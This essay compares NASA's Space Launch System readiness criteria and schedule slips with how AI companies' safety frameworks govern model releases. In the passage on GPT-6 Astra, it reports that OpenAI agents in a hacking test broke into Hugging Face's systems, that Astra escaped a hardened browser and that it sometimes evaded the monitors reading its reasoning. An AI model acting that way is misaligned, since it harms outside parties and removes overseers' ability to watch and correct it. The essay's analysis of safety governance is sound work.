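# Schedule Pressure and Launch Readiness: What NASA's Space Launch System Shows About AI Release Decisions

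## Readiness criteria for a rocket launch and for an AI release

A readiness criterion is a condition, set in advance, that must be met before a launch or release goes ahead. NASA, the US space agency, applies many such criteria to its Space Launch System (SLS), the heavy rocket that sends astronauts towards the Moon. Since 2023, AI companies have written their own criteria for frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. Launches and releases also have target dates, which matter to politicians, customers and rivals. If a criterion is still unmet when the date arrives, NASA or the company has to either move the date or change or waive the criterion.

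SLS is a useful comparison because its record is long and mostly public. Congress wanted the rocket ready by the end of 2016, but it first flew in November 2022. The delay could mean that NASA held to its criteria, planned badly, or both. The delay alone does not show whether NASA relaxed any safety limits under deadline pressure.

### The rocket and its two flights

The Space Launch System's core stage has four engines of a Space Shuttle design, which burn liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen. Two solid-fuel boosters supply most of the thrust at liftoff. The Orion crew capsule sits on top. Lockheed Martin builds the capsule, and Airbus builds the service module that powers and steers it. The rocket and capsule are part of Artemis, NASA's programme to return people to the Moon's surface, and have flown together twice.

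| | Artemis I | Artemis II |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 16 November 2022 | 1 April 2026 |
| Crew | None | Reid Wiseman, Victor Glover, Christina Koch, Jeremy Hansen |
| Route | Into orbit around the Moon and back | A day in high Earth orbit, then once around the far side of the Moon |
| Length | About 25 days | About 9 days |

Artemis II took people beyond low Earth orbit for the first time since Apollo 17 in 1972.

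### How NASA decides to launch

The readiness process begins years before the countdown, when engineers write requirements for what each part must deliver or withstand. The managers of three NASA programmes (the rocket, Orion and the ground systems in Florida) approve them. Many requirements are numbers, such as a load plus a margin. If hardware falls short, a manager may grant a waiver, which is formal permission to proceed without meeting a requirement. Engineers and safety officers outside the manager's reporting line can object.

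Contractors and NASA centres then test engines, tanks, valves and software against the requirements. The responsible engineers report the results, and the programme accepts the part or sends it back. Before Artemis II, for example, technicians found a leak in the hydraulics of an oxygen valve on one of the four main engines, and NASA replaced the whole engine in April 2025.

Once the assembled rocket is on the pad, the launch director and launch team run a wet dress rehearsal, a full practice countdown with the tanks filled that stops just before engine start. Mission managers then study the data and judge whether the team achieved enough. For Artemis II, NASA administrator Jared Isaacman said the agency would confirm a launch date only after a successful rehearsal and an analysis of its results. On 2 February 2026, hydrogen leaked during the rehearsal, and NASA gave up its February launch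 dates. A second rehearsal on 19 February went well, but two days later engineers noticed a fault in the helium flow, and the rocket went back to its assembly building for repairs.

At the flight readiness review, a formal meeting before a launch attempt, officials decide whether the vehicle and teams are ready. A senior official from headquarters chairs it. Programme managers, contractors, engineers and safety staff present their open problems and waivers, and each group states whether it is ready to fly. The reviewers draw on thousands of measurements, but they still have to judge whether the remaining risks are acceptable. On 12 March 2026 they polled "go" for an attempt on 1 April. A mission management team handles any new problems that appear between the review and the launch.

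On launch day, the team applies the launch commit criteria, which are measurable limits on conditions such as temperature, leaks and wind that must hold during the countdown. NASA's *Artemis II Weather Criteria* shows how exact they are. The team does not start filling the tanks if the average temperature over 24 hours, measured at two heights on the pad, is below 41.4°F (about 5°C). It does not launch if the temperature at both heights stays above 94.5°F (about 35°C) for 30 minutes, if peak winds exceed a limit of 29 to 39 knots, depending on height, or if the rocket would fly through rain. Lightning within 10 nautical miles of the flight path stops the launch for half an hour, unless cloud distance and electric-field readings meet specified conditions.

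That "unless" is part of the criterion. Engineers wrote the exception before there was a fuelled rocket on the pad and a closing launch window, so a team that uses it is following the rule. The launch director still has some discretion when the weather team reports a hazard that isn't on the list, and decides whether flying would expose the mission to it.

Shortly before liftoff, the launch director polls the team console by console, and a "no go" holds the count. Computers monitor the readings through the last minutes and stop the clock if one goes outside its limits. By then there is much less room for argument. Earlier reviewers can spend hours discussing an awkward test result, but the launch director has no discretion when a 45-knot gust hits the pad.

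### How an AI company decides to release a model

The AI industry has no single chain of this kind. Instead, each company publishes a safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards before release. The current ones at three leading developers are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). They cover only the gravest harms. OpenAI defines "severe" harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These frameworks began as voluntary policies, but laws are starting to impose requirements too. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European rules.

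A model first learns from large amounts of text and other data, and then through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and completed tasks. Research staff run this training, and some criteria already apply to it. OpenAI has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, and a model at the Critical level needs safeguards against severe harm during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. Companies also use new models internally before releasing them to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sorts the company's protections by stage, with sealed-off test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and defences against misuse for the public release.

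Developers next test for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or the ability to break into computers. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers and can add "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by human experts. Testers use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI still treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. Google DeepMind calls its equivalent tests "early warning evaluations". Anthropic does not commit to a fixed set of tests, saying it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

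Staff then compare the results with capability thresholds, the levels of a dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. Test scores mostly serve to flag models that may have crossed a threshold. OpenAI sets these scores in advance for its automated tests, but it decides whether a model has crossed the threshold by judging all the evidence. Google DeepMind uses "alert thresholds" for the same purpose. These may draw on expert opinion as well as scores, and the company concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". It may also move an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if staff find the risk acceptable and the model still far from the dangerous level.

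Anthropic's most specific figures are in its threshold for automated AI research. The company considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at a cost within a factor of five of the staff's, or if AI progress doubles its pace for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automation. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, effective scale grows 9-fold. Doubling the pace would fit two years' progress into one, for 81-fold growth. Someone must still judge whether automation plausibly had a large role, and Anthropic admits that the threshold has been hard to make measurable.

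When a model crosses a threshold, engineers build safeguards and test them. They train the model to refuse, add filters that catch dangerous exchanges, restrict who may use the most sensitive abilities, and protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) from theft. OpenAI chooses a measure for each safeguard and a level it should reach. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, then judges whether the safeguards together "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At its critical levels, Google DeepMind asks for a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic also prefers arguments to fixed lists of controls. It separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow on its own.

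All three companies allow rivals' conduct to count in some circumstances. At Google DeepMind, for example, staff may reason that a release adds little risk if an equally capable model is already public with weaker protections. Countdown rules make no such allowance, so the wind limit at the pad stays the same even if another country has launched in stronger winds.

Sign-off is a matter of judgement at every company. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what it means for release. After deciding, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If the argument for going ahead relies heavily on what competitors are doing, the board and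 the trust must approve it. Google DeepMind assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without naming it.

When a company releases a model, it publishes a system card that describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic also publishes broader Risk Reports every three to six months, on a schedule separate from its releases. A company may release the model in stages, so that a limited group gets the model, or its riskiest abilities, before everyone else.

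OpenAI went through roughly these steps in public when it released GPT-6 Astra in 2026. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company could not rule out that the model had a Critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet tighter security rules. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models, with the largest planned run still on hold. This was partly because of Astra and partly because other OpenAI agents, while taking a hacking test, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

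On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Staff worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, so they built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra again far outdid its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In sessions led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host machine. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, while Sol refused 59%.

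OpenAI released Astra two days later, at first limiting its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The company's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, reported that Astra sometimes evaded the monitors that read its reasoning when testers told it to.

An outsider can see that the measured 91.5% is better than 59%. OpenAI gave no required score for Astra alongside it. Anyone with a thermometer can check NASA's 94.5°F criterion, but an outsider has to rely on OpenAI's judgement about whether 91.5% was enough.

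### Four questions for each case

To find out whether a deadline overrode a criterion, one can put the same four questions to a rocket and to a model:

1. Was the criterion fixed in advance?
2. Did the people in charge meet it, change it or bypass it?
3. If they changed it, did evidence about the hazard, which could have come out the other way, support the change?
4. Did someone independent of the schedule approve the change?

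The answers sort cases into four outcomes.

| Outcome | The criterion | The evidence | The approval | The date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The schedule gives way | Stands | No change to justify | No change to approve | Moves |
| Justified revision | Changes on the record | A real test supports the change | Someone independent of the schedule agrees | May hold |
| Erosion | Loosens, or someone sets it aside, on the record | None, or a test that could only have gone one way | Often just the people who own the date | Holds |
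| Silent bypass | Stands on paper, unmet | Nobody asks for any | Nobody records a decision | Holds |

Erosion means loosening or bypassing a criterion because of time or money, without new evidence that the hazard is smaller. Justified revision means tightening or relaxing a criterion because of new evidence about the hazard. Anthropic makes nearly the same distinction for its published safety goals. It may revise them as its understanding improves, but it will try not to lower a goal merely because it failed to meet it. Moving Google DeepMind's alert threshold could be either erosion or justified revision, depending on how staff establish that the model is still far from danger.

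Real cases will not always fit a row neatly, because the criterion may be incomplete or a change may have evidence without independent approval, or the reverse. In 2025, OpenAI defined Critical hacking ability but not the matching safeguards, with an instruction to halt further development until it had specified them. A reviewer could judge whether a model had reached that level, but would find it much harder to judge whether its safeguards met the standard. A change with no evidence behind it still counts as erosion, even if someone independent signed it. Cases with good evidence that only the owner of the schedule has examined are harder to classify, because the evidence may well support a revision, but the person who found it convincing had a stake in that conclusion.

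The answers to the four questions show what happened to a criterion, but not why. Concluding that the deadline caused it requires more evidence, such as a memo, testimony, or a limit that changed in the last week before launch after staying the same for years.

Suppose a rocket valve must close within 4 seconds but takes 4.6 in the practice countdown. The launch window ends in five days, and the next one opens a month later. A launch manager who skips this window so that technicians can replace the valve is changing the schedule to meet the readiness criterion.

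For an example of a justified revision, suppose instead that the engineers look up the limit's purpose, which is to keep the pressure in the pipe behind the valve below 50 bar. They put a spare valve on a test stand, slow it to 6 seconds, and agree beforehand to keep the old limit if any reading exceeds 50 bar. The pressure peaks at 31 bar. A chief engineer who does not answer to the launch manager signs a new limit of 5 seconds, and the rocket flies on time.

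If the manager signs the same 5-second limit without test-stand results, arguing that the valve has closed every time so far and that little time is left in the launch window, the case is erosion, even though the written limit is identical. In a silent bypass, the limit stays at 4 seconds, the 4.6-second result stays in a data file, no one raises it at the readiness review, and the rocket launches. The flight may go perfectly in all of these cases, so no one can tell from a safe landing which of them occurred.

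The example also applies to AI if a refusal rate replaces the closing time. A company requires its model to refuse 95% of dangerous requests, and a week before release the model refuses 91%. Like NASA, the company can delay the release, or revise, erode or bypass the requirement. But it has no equivalent of the pressure gauge. To justify a lower limit, it would need to know how much harm a malicious user could do with answers to the extra 4% of requests, and a trial with human volunteers to measure this would probably take longer than a week.

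## Setting a launch date before the work is understood

Congress chose the first date for the Space Launch System before NASA had chosen a design. The NASA Authorization Act, which President Obama signed in October 2010, set a target of 31 December 2016 for a working rocket. *The anatomy of a delay* (Davis, 2017) recounts that when NASA presented the design in September 2011, NASA official Bill Gerstenmaier said the first test flight would come at the end of 2017, which was already a year past the Act's target.

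It flew on 16 November 2022, nearly six years after Congress's date. NASA changed the plan more than two dozen times on the way, and these were the main changes:

| When the date changed | New date for the first launch | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2011 | December 2017 | NASA's first plan for the chosen design |
| August 2014 | November 2018 | Too little money, and too low a chance of making 2017 |
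| April 2017 | 2019 | Weak welds, a late service module for Orion, a tornado |
| December 2017 | December 2019, or June 2020 at the latest | The same problems, now with a firm date |
| Late 2019 | November 2020 | Slow work on the core stage |
| February 2020 | April 2021, then mid to late 2021 | Core stage tests still to come |
| May 2020 | November 2021 | The pandemic, which closed the test site |
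| August to October 2021 | December 2021, then February 2022 | Assembly and tests in Florida ran late |
| December 2021 | March or April 2022 | A faulty engine controller |
| February and March 2022 | May, then June 2022 | Unfinished work before the practice countdown |
| April 2022 | August 2022 | A hydrogen leak, a stuck valve and an unreliable nitrogen supply on the ground |
| August to November 2022 | 16 November 2022 | A false temperature reading, another hydrogen leak, two hurricanes |

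The tornado and the pandemic, which were outside NASA's control, explain only a small part of the total delay. The launch date had already slipped by almost two years when the tornado struck in February 2017, and by more than four when the pandemic closed the test site in March 2020.

### The chance of meeting both the budget and the date

The 2014 change happened without any part failing. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Space Launch System* (2014) that NASA's funding might fall $400 million short of what a 2017 launch needed. The rocket's programme office put the likelihood of a damaging shortfall at 90%, according to SpaceNews, and thought it could cause a six-month delay. Known threats to the core stage could also use up as much as 70% of the seven months of spare time in its schedule.

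NASA quantifies uncertainty about a project's cost and schedule with the joint confidence level, the probability that the project will both cost no more than its target and finish no later than its target date (NASA, 2012). If C is the final cost, T the finish date, and c and t the targets, this probability is P(C ≤ c and T ≤ t).

To estimate the joint confidence level, analysts lay out the project as a network of activities and attach a cost to each. They add a list of known risks, each with a likelihood and an impact, and put a range around each cost and duration. A computer then simulates the project many times with values drawn at random from those ranges. Each run gives a finish date and a total cost. If 700 runs out of 1,000 meet both targets, the joint confidence level is 70%.

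Since 2009, NASA's policy has been to budget projects at a 70% confidence level, meaning an estimated 70% chance of meeting both cost and schedule targets, and to fund them at no less than the 50% level, though senior officials can approve exceptions. *Audit of NASA's Joint Cost and Schedule Confidence Level Process* (2015), by NASA's inspector general, describes the 50% level as the agreement with the project's manager and the 70% level as the commitment to the outside world. A project can therefore have two dates. In 2014, NASA promised Congress that the Space Launch System would be ready by November 2018 but kept working towards December 2017. Engineers then found that a new welding tower in New Orleans was misaligned, and the repairs helped push the internal date to July 2018.

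A 70% target is hard to reach when a launch depends on many tasks. Suppose ten tasks must all be complete by the same day, each is 90% likely to finish on time, and none affects another. The chance that all ten finish on time is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. Each of the ten managers can honestly report that they are very likely to make the date, and the launch will still probably be late. For a 70% chance overall, each task would have to be about 96.5% likely to finish on time.

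Real tasks affect one another. If a shortage of money delays all ten together, they also tend to be on time together, and the overall chance can rise towards 90%. Spare days help too, because a late task can use them up without delaying the launch. But the example does describe the last stage of a project like this one, in which the rocket, the capsule and the ground systems all had to be ready before launch. If three independent programmes each had a 70% chance of being ready, all three would be ready only 34% of the time.

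The November 2018 date had a 70% joint confidence level, and the rocket missed it by four years. A single miss proves little about the method, since three in ten such dates are expected to be missed, but the size of this one is more telling. In 2015 the NASA OIG auditors thought the method was improving NASA's estimates overall, but they warned that it could not fully allow for risks nobody had listed, unstable funding or work that turned out harder than expected. They examined nine projects closely and found serious weaknesses in the schedules, risk lists or cost estimates of five. Later, Boeing, which built the core stage, was found to have left more than 900 engine section brackets out of its schedule. A simulation only varies the lengths of the tasks it includes, so it could not account for this missing work.

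### How the spare time ran out

Schedule reserve, or margin, is time that planners set aside for unexpected problems. In July 2016 GAO (2016) urged NASA to reassess how much reserve the rocket and ground programmes had left. Nine months later, about 19 months before November 2018, GAO's *NASA Human Space Exploration* (2017) reported that the rocket had 80 days left, the ground systems had 28 and Orion had none.

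NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which manages the rocket, advises 30 days of margin for every year left before launch. The rocket's 80 days were enough by that rule, but they were of little use because Orion's service module was already late and the capsule had no spare days. Welders had also only just resumed work on the rocket's core stage, after stopping for months because tests showed that some welds were too weak. The tornado had damaged about half the facilities at the New Orleans factory, though it spared the flight hardware. Software for all three programmes was also behind schedule, according to the inspector general's findings that month, reproduced in SpaceRef's *NASA OIG* (2017).

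The rocket programme also had little money in reserve to make up for some of the lost time. NASA OIG's *NASA's Management of Space Launch System Program Costs and Contracts* (2020) found that until 2019 the programme usually held back 1 to 2% of its development budget for surprises. Marshall's guidance calls for 10 to 30%. A manager with no money in reserve often has to put off a repair until the next budget, which delays the work.

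NASA did not contest the warning. Gerstenmaier had already written to GAO that keeping to November 2018 was not in the programme's best interest, SpaceNews reported. In May 2017 the agency confirmed that the launch would slip to 2019 and announced that the first flight would carry no crew.

The next plan aimed for December 2019 and kept six months in reserve. Within a year that reserve was gone too, mostly used up on the engine section at the bottom of the core stage. In late 2017 the schedule showed four months of work left there, and a year later it showed eleven. GAO's *NASA Human Space Exploration* (2019) describes the problems behind the delay. Boeing started with about 100 technicians, partly to save money, and ended up needing about 250. Technicians began building before all the work instructions were written, so they could do only the jobs that had them. The fuel lines also contained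 residue and debris because Boeing hadn't checked how its suppliers cleaned them.

Boeing officials attributed the delay partly to NASA, saying it had revised its estimates of the forces on the rocket three times after the main design review, which made some older equipment unusable. NASA's managers replied that they had updated the estimates as they learned more, and GAO noted that the Space Shuttle had gone through five rounds of such revisions. Boeing also blamed a funding cut in 2015, but that explanation is weaker. The company had expected a $150 million shortfall that year, and the actual shortfall was $53 million. NASA then added nearly $1 billion to the contract in 2016.

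By March 2020 the official launch date was November 2020, which NASA OIG called unrealistic. NASA had lost schedule margin without replacing it, so its launch projections had become unreliable. The core stage was the most visible problem, but even if Boeing had finished it in time for a November 2018 launch, the boosters and engines would not have been ready.

### Why the programme survived

A commercial project this late might well have lost its funding, but the rocket's budget grew from about $1.5 billion in 2012 to $2.6 billion in 2022. Congress had ordered the rocket by law and told NASA to use existing contracts and parts from the Shuttle and from Constellation, the cancelled Moon programme that preceded the rocket. This kept work going to established contractors in states whose senators defended the programme. It also gave NASA little leverage in negotiations, because these were the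 only companies the agency thought could do the job. When the White House proposed in 2025 to end the rocket after its third flight, Congress provided $4.1 billion for a fourth and a fifth.

The delays could have put the programme at risk through one formal rule. If development costs grow more than 30% over the baseline, Congress must reauthorise the project or work has to stop within a set period. In its 2017 plan, NASA moved about $782 million of costs from the first flight to later ones, on the grounds that they belonged there, but did not lower the baseline to match. It then reported growth of 14.7%. GAO lowered the baseline and calculated growth of 29.0%. The inspector general put growth at 33% or more by the end of fiscal year 2019 and told NASA to notify Congress, which it agreed to do.

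The 30% limit is a kind of criterion, but it protects the budget rather than the crew. NASA kept the limit and changed what counted toward it. This shows that a criterion can become less effective without being rewritten, though it is not evidence of how NASA treated safety limits.

### Did the date give way to readiness?

NASA appears to have repeatedly moved the launch date to fit the work. Welders stopped when the welds were weak, which delayed the launch, and NASA waited for Orion when it was late. Political support made this easier because delays did not threaten the programme, so managers had less reason to fly before they were ready. Most of the entries in the table belong under "the schedule gives way", one of the four outcomes above.

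A launch date can do damage well before it slips. From 2014 Boeing and NASA were working to a compressed core stage schedule, and people on a compressed schedule start the next job before finishing the last. The ground systems team considered installing and testing equipment at the same time, which its officials admitted would make the work more complex. The plan left no spare days between finishing the core stage and its main engine test, or between that test and shipping the stage to Florida, so repairing any fault found in the test would have threatened the launch date. Later disputes over tests grew out of schedules like this one.

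The two readings are compatible because they concern different years. An unrealistic date can put pressure on the work for three years and then be postponed in the fourth. In the engine section, the pressure did not even save time, because technicians fitting fuel lines had to share a cramped space with other workers, which slowed everyone down. GAO (2018) listed the "aggressive schedules" and thin reserves among NASA's risky management decisions.

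A programme can use up all its schedule margin and still hold to every safety limit at the pad, so lost margin doesn't show that a rocket is unready. It does make the limits harder to hold to, because each new problem now causes a public delay. The Space Launch System's managers worked under that pressure for years. Evidence of whether they loosened a limit or test because of it would have to come from the records of particular limits and tests.

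### How an AI company arrives at a release date

An AI company's release dates come from pressures such as competition and investment, rather than from a legislature. OpenAI presented its GPT-4o model on 13 May 2024, a day before Google opened its annual developer conference. Investors also influence release dates, because they pay for computing power long before customers do. By November 2025 OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman, and needed fast growth to justify them.

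The clearest public example of a rival's launch changing a company's plans is OpenAI's response to Gemini 3. Google released the model on 18 November 2025, and it beat OpenAI's models on many standard tests. On 1 December Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. He put off work on advertising, shopping and health agents, and a personal assistant called Pulse so that people could concentrate on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had overruled employees who wanted more time to improve it. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason it came that week.

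If the Journal's account is right, OpenAI kept its launch date despite employees' request for a delay, whereas the rocket's date usually slipped. The employees reportedly wanted the delay to improve the product, and nothing in the public accounts shows that OpenAI changed a capability threshold or skipped a required safeguard. The code red is therefore good evidence of schedule pressure, but it does little to show that safety standards eroded.

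The comparison with NASA is weakest on how far ahead the date is set. NASA named its date six years ahead, while an AI company may choose one a few weeks ahead and often announces it on the day of release. The shorter plan leaves less time for the company's estimate of the work to prove wrong. It also means that the public usually can't see when a date slips. The rocket's delays are public, as are its 80, 28 and 0 days of schedule reserve in April 2017, but AI companies publish no such figures.

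An AI company can also keep its launch date and release less, as OpenAI did with Astra's hacking abilities, while NASA's rocket needs all four of its engines at launch. But a company may not know how much work its safeguards will need until it has tested the finished model, whereas NASA knew in 2014 that it needed a core stage. If a developer learns in the last month that its model has crossed a threshold, meeting the release date may depend on work that nobody had planned.

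### NASA's current dates

NASA now also has a rival. Its administrator, Jared Isaacman, said in October 2026 that China would be able to land astronauts on the Moon within three years. In remarks that Cowing published in *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026*, he called it a delusion that "more time, more money, and flying less somehow make our work safer". He is partly right. Launch teams lose practice when years pass between flights, and the extra years before 2022 came largely from poor planning rather than extra safety work. But some of that time did go into safety, including the months when the welders stopped.

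NASA aims to launch Artemis III, the rocket's third flight, in 2027. The mission will now test docking in Earth orbit instead of landing on the Moon. Isaacman was "extremely confident" of that date in August, when workers had stacked four of the ten booster segments, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA Administrator ‘extremely confident’ in Artemis 3 mission in 2027* (2026). The plan requires three different rockets to launch in sequence: Blue Origin's New Glenn with a test lander, then the Space Launch System with Orion and its crew, then SpaceX's Starship. The arithmetic of the ten tasks applies here because the full mission needs all three launches.

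When NASA announced the Artemis programme in 2019, it was aiming for a first landing in 2024. The target is now 2028, on Artemis IV. CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) reported that NASA will wait for test results before choosing between the SpaceX and Blue Origin landers, which may improve the odds of having a lander in time. If each had an even chance of being ready, and their problems were unrelated, the chance of having at least one would be 75%. But the rocket, Orion, the spacesuits and the ground systems must all be ready too, and they have no substitutes.

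## The 2017 proposal to fly a crew on the first launch

In early 2017, as the first launch was slipping from 2018 to 2019, NASA considered putting astronauts on it. NASA had planned to fly Exploration Mission-1, later renamed Artemis I, with an empty capsule and to send a crew on the second flight in 2021. The change could have allowed a crewed flight up to two years sooner, but on a rocket that had never flown.

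### What the White House asked for

The idea came out of talks between NASA and the incoming Trump administration's transition team, amid concern about delays, SpaceNews reported. Bill Gerstenmaier, who ran human spaceflight at NASA, thought the administration might have gotten the idea from NASA engineers' existing plan to put seats and mannequins in the capsule, according to The Space Review's *The risks and benefits of accelerating crewed SLS missions*.

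On 15 February, acting administrator Robert Lightfoot announced that he had asked Gerstenmaier for a feasibility study. NASA told the study team to assume two astronauts and a launch in mid-2019. The White House set no limit on cost or date, but Gerstenmaier considered only versions that could launch by the end of 2019, because after that NASA "might as well" wait for the second flight.

The capsule lacked a working life support system, crew displays and controls, and an active abort system to carry it away from a failing rocket. Astronauts could not have opened the hatches from the inside. Lightfoot explained in a memo, published in SpaceRef's *NASA Internal Memo* (2017), that NASA had left these features off to save money on the first flight and spread the cost over later ones. Technicians would have had to take apart finished sections to add the missing features. The rocket's upper stage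 also was not certified to carry people.

A crew would have changed the mission as well as the capsule:

| | Planned flight | Flight with a crew |
|---|---|---|
| People on board | None | Two |
| Route | Into a distant orbit around the Moon | A day in Earth orbit, then once around the Moon |
| Length | About three weeks | Eight or nine days |
| Launch date, as of May 2017 | 2019 | First half of 2020 |
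| Extra cost | None | $600 million to $900 million |

The crew would have flown a "free return" route, on which the Moon's gravity swings the capsule back towards Earth even if its main engine fails. NASA had planned essentially the same flight for the second mission.

### The decision and the reasons for it

Lightfoot and Gerstenmaier announced on 12 May that the first flight would stay uncrewed. They had found a crewed flight technically feasible, and Gerstenmaier said he had expected far more problems. But adding a crew would cost more, delay the launch and increase the risk. Lightfoot told reporters that NASA and the White House made the decision together, according to The Space Review's *No rush for Mars*.

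Officials gave several reasons for not flying a crew. Lightfoot's message to staff, which appears in SpaceRef's *NASA Decision On Crewed EM-1 Feasibility*, cited "cost, risk, and technical factors". Gebhardt wrote in *NASA will not put a crew on EM-1, cites cost* that cost, not safety, was the main reason, as did Spaceflight101 in *NASA Opts for Uncrewed Debut of SLS Rocket*. The two articles share some phrasing, so the second may not be independent confirmation. CBS News' *NASA rules out crew on first flight of super rocket* gave technical risk and cost equal weight.

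Cost probably mattered most, at least to the White House. Gebhardt wrote that officials at the briefing called it a major reason the White House agreed. Lightfoot's July memo also suggests that no single safety finding ruled out a crew. He wrote that astronauts could have flown if NASA had received enough money in time, accepted more risk and launched in early 2020.

The sum would have added only 3 to 4% to the roughly $23 billion that NASA expected to spend on the rocket, capsule and ground systems through the first flight. But NASA needed the money quickly, and the administration was preparing to cut civilian spending.

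Outsiders cannot check how NASA weighed the risk. Officials said they would not release the study because it was not in the form of a report and contained export-controlled information, according to SpacePolicyOnline.com's *First SLS/Orion Launch Slips to 2019, No Crew*. Lightfoot's summary gives no estimate of how much a crewed flight would have raised the chance of losing the astronauts.

### The arguments for and against a crew

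Greg Autry, who had just resigned as the administration's liaison to NASA, argued for flying a crew in Scientific American's *Trump Adviser Urges NASA to Fly Crew on Crucial Test Flight*. He thought NASA could no longer afford to spend over $1 billion on a flight that was only a test. In his view, the engines, boosters and capsule were already "very proven", and the programme needed visible achievements to avoid being cancelled like its predecessor, Constellation.

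He had a point about the hardware. Davis (2017) noted in *A repeat of the space shuttle's bold test flight* that all four engines had flown on the Space Shuttle and that the boosters were shuttle boosters with extra segments. An Orion capsule had also orbited the Earth in 2014, after launching on a different rocket. Lightfoot saw benefits too, writing that a crew would make people concentrate harder on difficult problems and that the second flight could then attempt a more demanding route.

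The proposal had one precedent, in April 1981, when John Young and Bob Crippen flew the shuttle Columbia on its first launch. NASA had little choice, because the shuttle needed pilots to land it, whereas Orion can fly itself. When Davis asked about the new rocket, Crippen said that flying it without a crew first seemed like "a good idea".

The 1981 flight came closer to disaster than its success suggests. In the Aerospace America article *It would be a mistake to rush a crew aboard untried NASA vehicles*, former shuttle astronaut Tom Jones listed what went wrong. A pressure wave from the boosters damaged the shuttle's structure and forced a control flap past its limits. Sixteen heat shield tiles came off on the way up, and during reentry hot gas got past a badly fitted tile and buckled a landing gear door.

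*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) later used 30 years of flight experience to estimate, in hindsight, the risk at each stage of the shuttle's life. Its estimate for the first flight was a 1 in 12 chance of losing the crew, as reported in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014). Earlier predictions had ranged from 1 in 35 to 1 in 10,000. Much of the gap came from hazards that engineers did not know about or had underestimated.

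These numbers support testing a rocket before people board it, but one successful test proves little, because a vehicle with a 1 in 12 chance of disaster still returns safely 11 times out of 12. Hamlin found that the shuttle's risk barely fell over its first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with the main hazards. A test flight is most useful when engineers examine the returned vehicle and act on any damage they find.

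Benjamin and colleagues also provide some evidence that supports Autry. Delta's designers started with an older rocket, Thor, and replaced its unreliable parts. By Delta's first flight, hidden hazards added almost no risk beyond that of the known ones. The new Moon rocket's engines and boosters were similarly based on older designs.

But the parts that would keep a crew alive were newer. Lightfoot named the heat shield as the largest technical risk. NASA had replaced the single-piece design flown in 2014 with one made of blocks, so engineers had learned little about the new shield from that flight. The life support system had never flown as a whole. I think Autry's argument fails here because proven engines don't help astronauts much if the capsule cannot protect them on the way home.

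An empty capsule also allowed a tougher test. Gerstenmaier said in collectSPACE's *NASA forgoes crew on first Space Launch System mission, slips flight to 2019* (2017) that NASA would push an uncrewed vehicle "as hard as we can", while a crew would first spend several orbits near the Earth in case something failed. National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* reported that the heat shield suffered unexpected damage on the uncrewed flight in 2022, although a NASA official later said that a crew would have been safe.

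Since the rocket's conception, NASA's Astronaut Office had opposed putting a crew on its first launch, according to Gebhardt. NASA also required more of SpaceX, which had to fly the latest version of its Falcon 9 rocket at least seven times before NASA astronauts could use it.

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created in 1968 to advise NASA, was more guarded. Its chair, Patricia Sanders, said in February that the panel was not proposing an answer, but that NASA should explain openly what benefits justified the risk (Klotz, 2017, *Putting Astronauts on SLS Debut Flight Sparks Safety Group's Concern*). After NASA decided against flying a crew, the panel agreed that doing so would have added "significant" risk and required money that nobody could guarantee. The panel's *Annual Report for 2017* (2018) added that engineers would have had to speed up work on life support and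 might have tested it less rigorously as a result.

### Did a deadline override readiness?

NASA kept to the plan it had held since 2011, which was to fly the rocket without a crew first. In January 2018, the panel reported that it had seen no sign anywhere in the agency of schedule pressure driving decisions that would harm safety.

The episode shows how a deadline could have eroded the criteria. If NASA had promised a crewed launch in 2019 or 2020, each late test of the life support system would have threatened the date. Gebhardt expected that managers might have to approve many waivers for equipment that did not meet the rules for carrying people. None of this happened, so the episode is evidence only of a danger that people recognised at the time.

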